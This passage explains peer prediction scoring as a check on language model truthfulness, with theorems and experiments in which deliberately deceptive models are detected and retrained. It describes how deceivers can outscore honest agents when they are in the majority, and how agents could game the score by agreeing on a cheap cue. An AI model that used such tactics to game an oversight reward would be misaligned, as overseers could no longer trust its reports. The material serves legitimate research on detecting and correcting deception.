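The expert never says which answer is right. The scheme relies on well-informed answers being more useful for predicting other answers. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but a wrong answer can't help the expert predict a better one.

### What the two theorems promise

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts agree on how likely each combination of answers is. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score. The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about another. Under honest reporting, a source's expected score for each target is the mutual information between their answers, which is 0.19 in the replication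 example. Altering an answer can't add information, so no rule for altering answers can raise the expected score.

The theorem as printed applies the highest-payoff result to every agent, including the experts, but the proof covers only the participants. An expert scores higher when answers are easier to predict. In the replication example, it would average about −1.19 per prediction with honest participants and 0 with participants that always say "yes". This gap in the proof doesn't affect the experiments, because they didn't train the experts. It could matter if developers later used these scores to reward experts, as Qiu and colleagues suggest doing if even weak models become untrustworthy.

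Shared beliefs are unrealistic, so the second theorem allows each agent's beliefs to be an independent draw from one population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

(16(I + L)/ε) × ln((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here, I is the limit on how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, L is the limit on how far any two agents' beliefs can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. ε is the most an agent can gain by deviating, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The reasoning is that a lie tailored to one expert's beliefs won't work on a large and varied group.

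In the replication example, I is 0.92, and L is 0.69 if agents' probabilities for an answer differ by at most a factor of two. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires just over 1,000 participants and 1,000 experts, and an agent could still gain 0.1 by lying, which is half the reward for honesty. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires more than a million of each, with the other values unchanged. Smaller groups may work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

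### Training a deceptive model to be truthful

Qiu and colleagues tested the score as a training reward on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, such as maths, medicine and law. They had the answer keys but used them only to measure the results. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The scores came from a single expert with only 0.135 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

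This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert could not reliably answer most of the questions itself. It worked better than training on a model judge's grades, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

However, the test favoured peer prediction in some respects. Only one of the four participants had instructions to deceive, so most of the answers came from honest models. The researchers also scored a fixed set of answers before training, so the model had no chance to explore what the expert would reward. Peer prediction training had little effect on Llama models that hadn't first learned to deceive, so the evidence supports using it to restore truthfulness rather than to improve it.

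### Small experts and large participants

In other experiments, Qiu and colleagues asked copies of the same model to answer either honestly or with convincing falsehoods, then tested how well the scores distinguished the two. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more accurate as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. The pattern was similar with the model that Wen and colleagues had made misleading through ordinary RLHF.

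The proposed explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies heavily on the source. Its prediction therefore gets much better when the source is honest and much worse when the source is deceptive. An expert as capable as the participants relies less on the source, so the two scores are closer together.

Model size is not a complete guide to how well peer prediction works. Across many pairings of expert and participants, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, where chance would give 50. The best result came from a 7-billion-parameter expert with smaller participants of 1.5 billion parameters.

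Another test measured whether the scores tracked correct answers rather than honest ones. The participants were models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
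| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because answers are marked either right or wrong. With the largest expert, peer prediction tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones, and a judge of the same size did better than peer prediction with any expert. A developer with a capable and trustworthy judge should therefore use it instead of peer prediction. Qiu and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, but this means the method still depends on some ground truth.

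The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.75 for physics, but only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore worked best in subjects where answers are comparatively easy to check by other means. Agents may disagree less about what to expect in technical subjects, which would bring them closer to satisfying the theorems' assumptions.

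### When half the participants deceive

The theorems only protect against a participant that deviates alone. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, one deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. Because the training method favors the top-scoring answers, it would have reinforced deception in those groups. These deceivers scored higher even though they hadn't agreed on a story and had only been told to give false answers.

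An expert with 0.36 billion parameters did better. With it, a participant that switched from honesty to deception scored lower on average, no matter how many of the other three were deceptive. However, the ranking of honest and deceptive participants became unreliable when three of the four were deceptive. Small experts also did well in separate tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, or with models from different families. This is evidence that the score doesn't simply measure similarity to the majority.

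Miller and colleagues suggest some defences against deliberate collusion. The program can choose at random which agent to compare a report with, and delay the choice until all the reports are in. It can also look for suspicious patterns and send those cases to an outside expert. Another option is to make each agent's gain another agent's loss, so the whole group can't profit by colluding. But honest work then earns nothing on average either, so the group would have no reason to prefer it.

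### Errors that models share

Language models can make the same mistake without colluding, because many of them learn from much of the same text and may have absorbed the same misconceptions. The score in the replication example is 0.19 whether the agents agree because both recognised weak statistics or because both learned the same faulty rule of thumb. Their reports are honest in both cases, so the scheme achieves what the theorems guarantee, but the conclusions may still be false.

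An agent that recognises a shared error has a reason to hide it. Suppose an agent re-analyses the data and concludes that a famous finding won't replicate. It is 90 per cent sure that the other agent will say "yes", because both learned about the finding from the same textbooks. With the scores above, "no" scores −0.78 on average and "yes" scores 0.33. As with an imperfect judge, the highest-scoring report is the one the agent expects others to believe. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that each participant has only one piece of private information.

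Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on a review panel, where an economist can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. They recommend asking separately for anything that helps predict the other reports. A research agent could report both its own conclusion and the answer it expects from a model given only the published literature. Schoenebeck and Yu have one of the agents make the forecast, because that agent may also know the context. A forecaster who knows about the textbooks already expects "yes", so an agent that repeats it earns almost nothing.

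Neither remedy works if every agent sincerely believes the textbooks. Using models from different families may help, but only if their training data differ on the question. None of the experiments by Qiu and colleagues isolates the effect of shared errors. Researchers could isolate it by fine-tuning several participants on the same false claim and measuring whether an honest participant without that training still scores higher.

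### Agreeing on a cheap cue

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that shared information can undermine peer prediction even if it has nothing to do with the question. Their main example is students grading each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can see its length at a glance. If all the students grade by length, their grades match perfectly.

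The same could happen with replication. Suppose half of all papers have a long title, and both agents say "yes" to exactly those papers. Each report predicts the other with certainty, so the reward is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, even with a forecaster that has learned their habits. That is more than three times the reward for honest investigation, and the agents don't have to investigate. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would make up for the work of investigating, but it would also multiply the extra reward for using title length instead.

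Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this for any scheme that relies only on the agents' reports and is designed without knowledge of how their information is distributed. If careful work takes effort and observing a simple cue takes none, there are always circumstances in which every agent would be better off reporting a cue, because the scheme can't distinguish agreement based on careful work from agreement based on a shared cue.

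Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) studied a partial remedy that scores two agents over many questions. The score is the rate at which they agree on the same question minus the rate at which their answers to different questions would match by chance. The table compares this method with the two kinds of forecaster.

| What both agents do | Fixed forecasts | Forecasts that adjust to the agents | Agreement beyond chance |
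|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate and report honestly | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Swap "yes" and "no" | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Always say "yes" | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the cue | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The last two schemes remove the reward for always giving the same answer, but all three reward reporting the cue more than honest investigation. If the designer knows which cue the agents might use, the forecaster can account for that cue before seeing any report. Reporting the cue then adds nothing to the forecast and earns 0, while honest investigation still earns 0.19. This works only for cues the designer has thought of, and a language model may respond to features of a text that no person would notice.

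Training might not lead agents to a cue. If all the others investigate honestly, an agent that reports title length earns 0, so it has no incentive to switch alone. But if the source and the target are copies of one model, each training update changes both, and they could move towards a cue together.

### A few trusted checks

Gao and colleagues favour checking a random sample of the reports against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who grades some of the essays. The evaluator can make mistakes, as long as the mistakes aren't biased. A designer could keep peer prediction for the unchecked reports, or drop it and pay a fixed amount for them.

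Giving unchecked reports a fixed score is simpler than using peer prediction and requires fewer checks. Suppose the effort of investigating a finding is equivalent to losing 0.02 points, and a trusted reviewer's judgement is as closely related to the agent's as the second agent's was. On a checked report, honest work then scores 0.19 before subtracting effort, and reporting the cue scores 0. If unchecked reports receive a fixed score, honest work is the better choice when the probability of a check is above 0.02/0.19, or about 10 per cent. If they receive peer prediction scores, honest work averages 0.17 after subtracting effort, while reporting the cue scores 0.69 on every unchecked report. Agents that can coordinate will then prefer the cue unless the reviewer checks more than three-quarters of the reports.

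Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the best outcome for everyone, under conditions that hold for all the general schemes they knew of. If unchecked reports earn a fixed payment instead, each agent also does best by being honest whatever the others do, because the others' reports no longer affect its reward. They had earlier used such a system for peer grading in a large class over three years, and report that it worked well.

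The comparison matters less if agents can't find a common cue, and it doesn't apply if no trusted evaluation exists for any question of that kind. For predictions about replication, some evaluations usually exist. Developers could run a few replications themselves, keep the results private, and mix those findings with the unresolved ones so that agents can't tell which reports the judge will check. As with other audits, a larger reward for passing a check would allow somewhat fewer checks.

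Peer prediction can also help human reviewers choose which cases to examine, such as those where two agents from different model families disagree about a finding, or where one agent's reports suddenly become much easier to predict from another's. Reviewers should still choose some cases at random, because agents that make the same error won't disagree.
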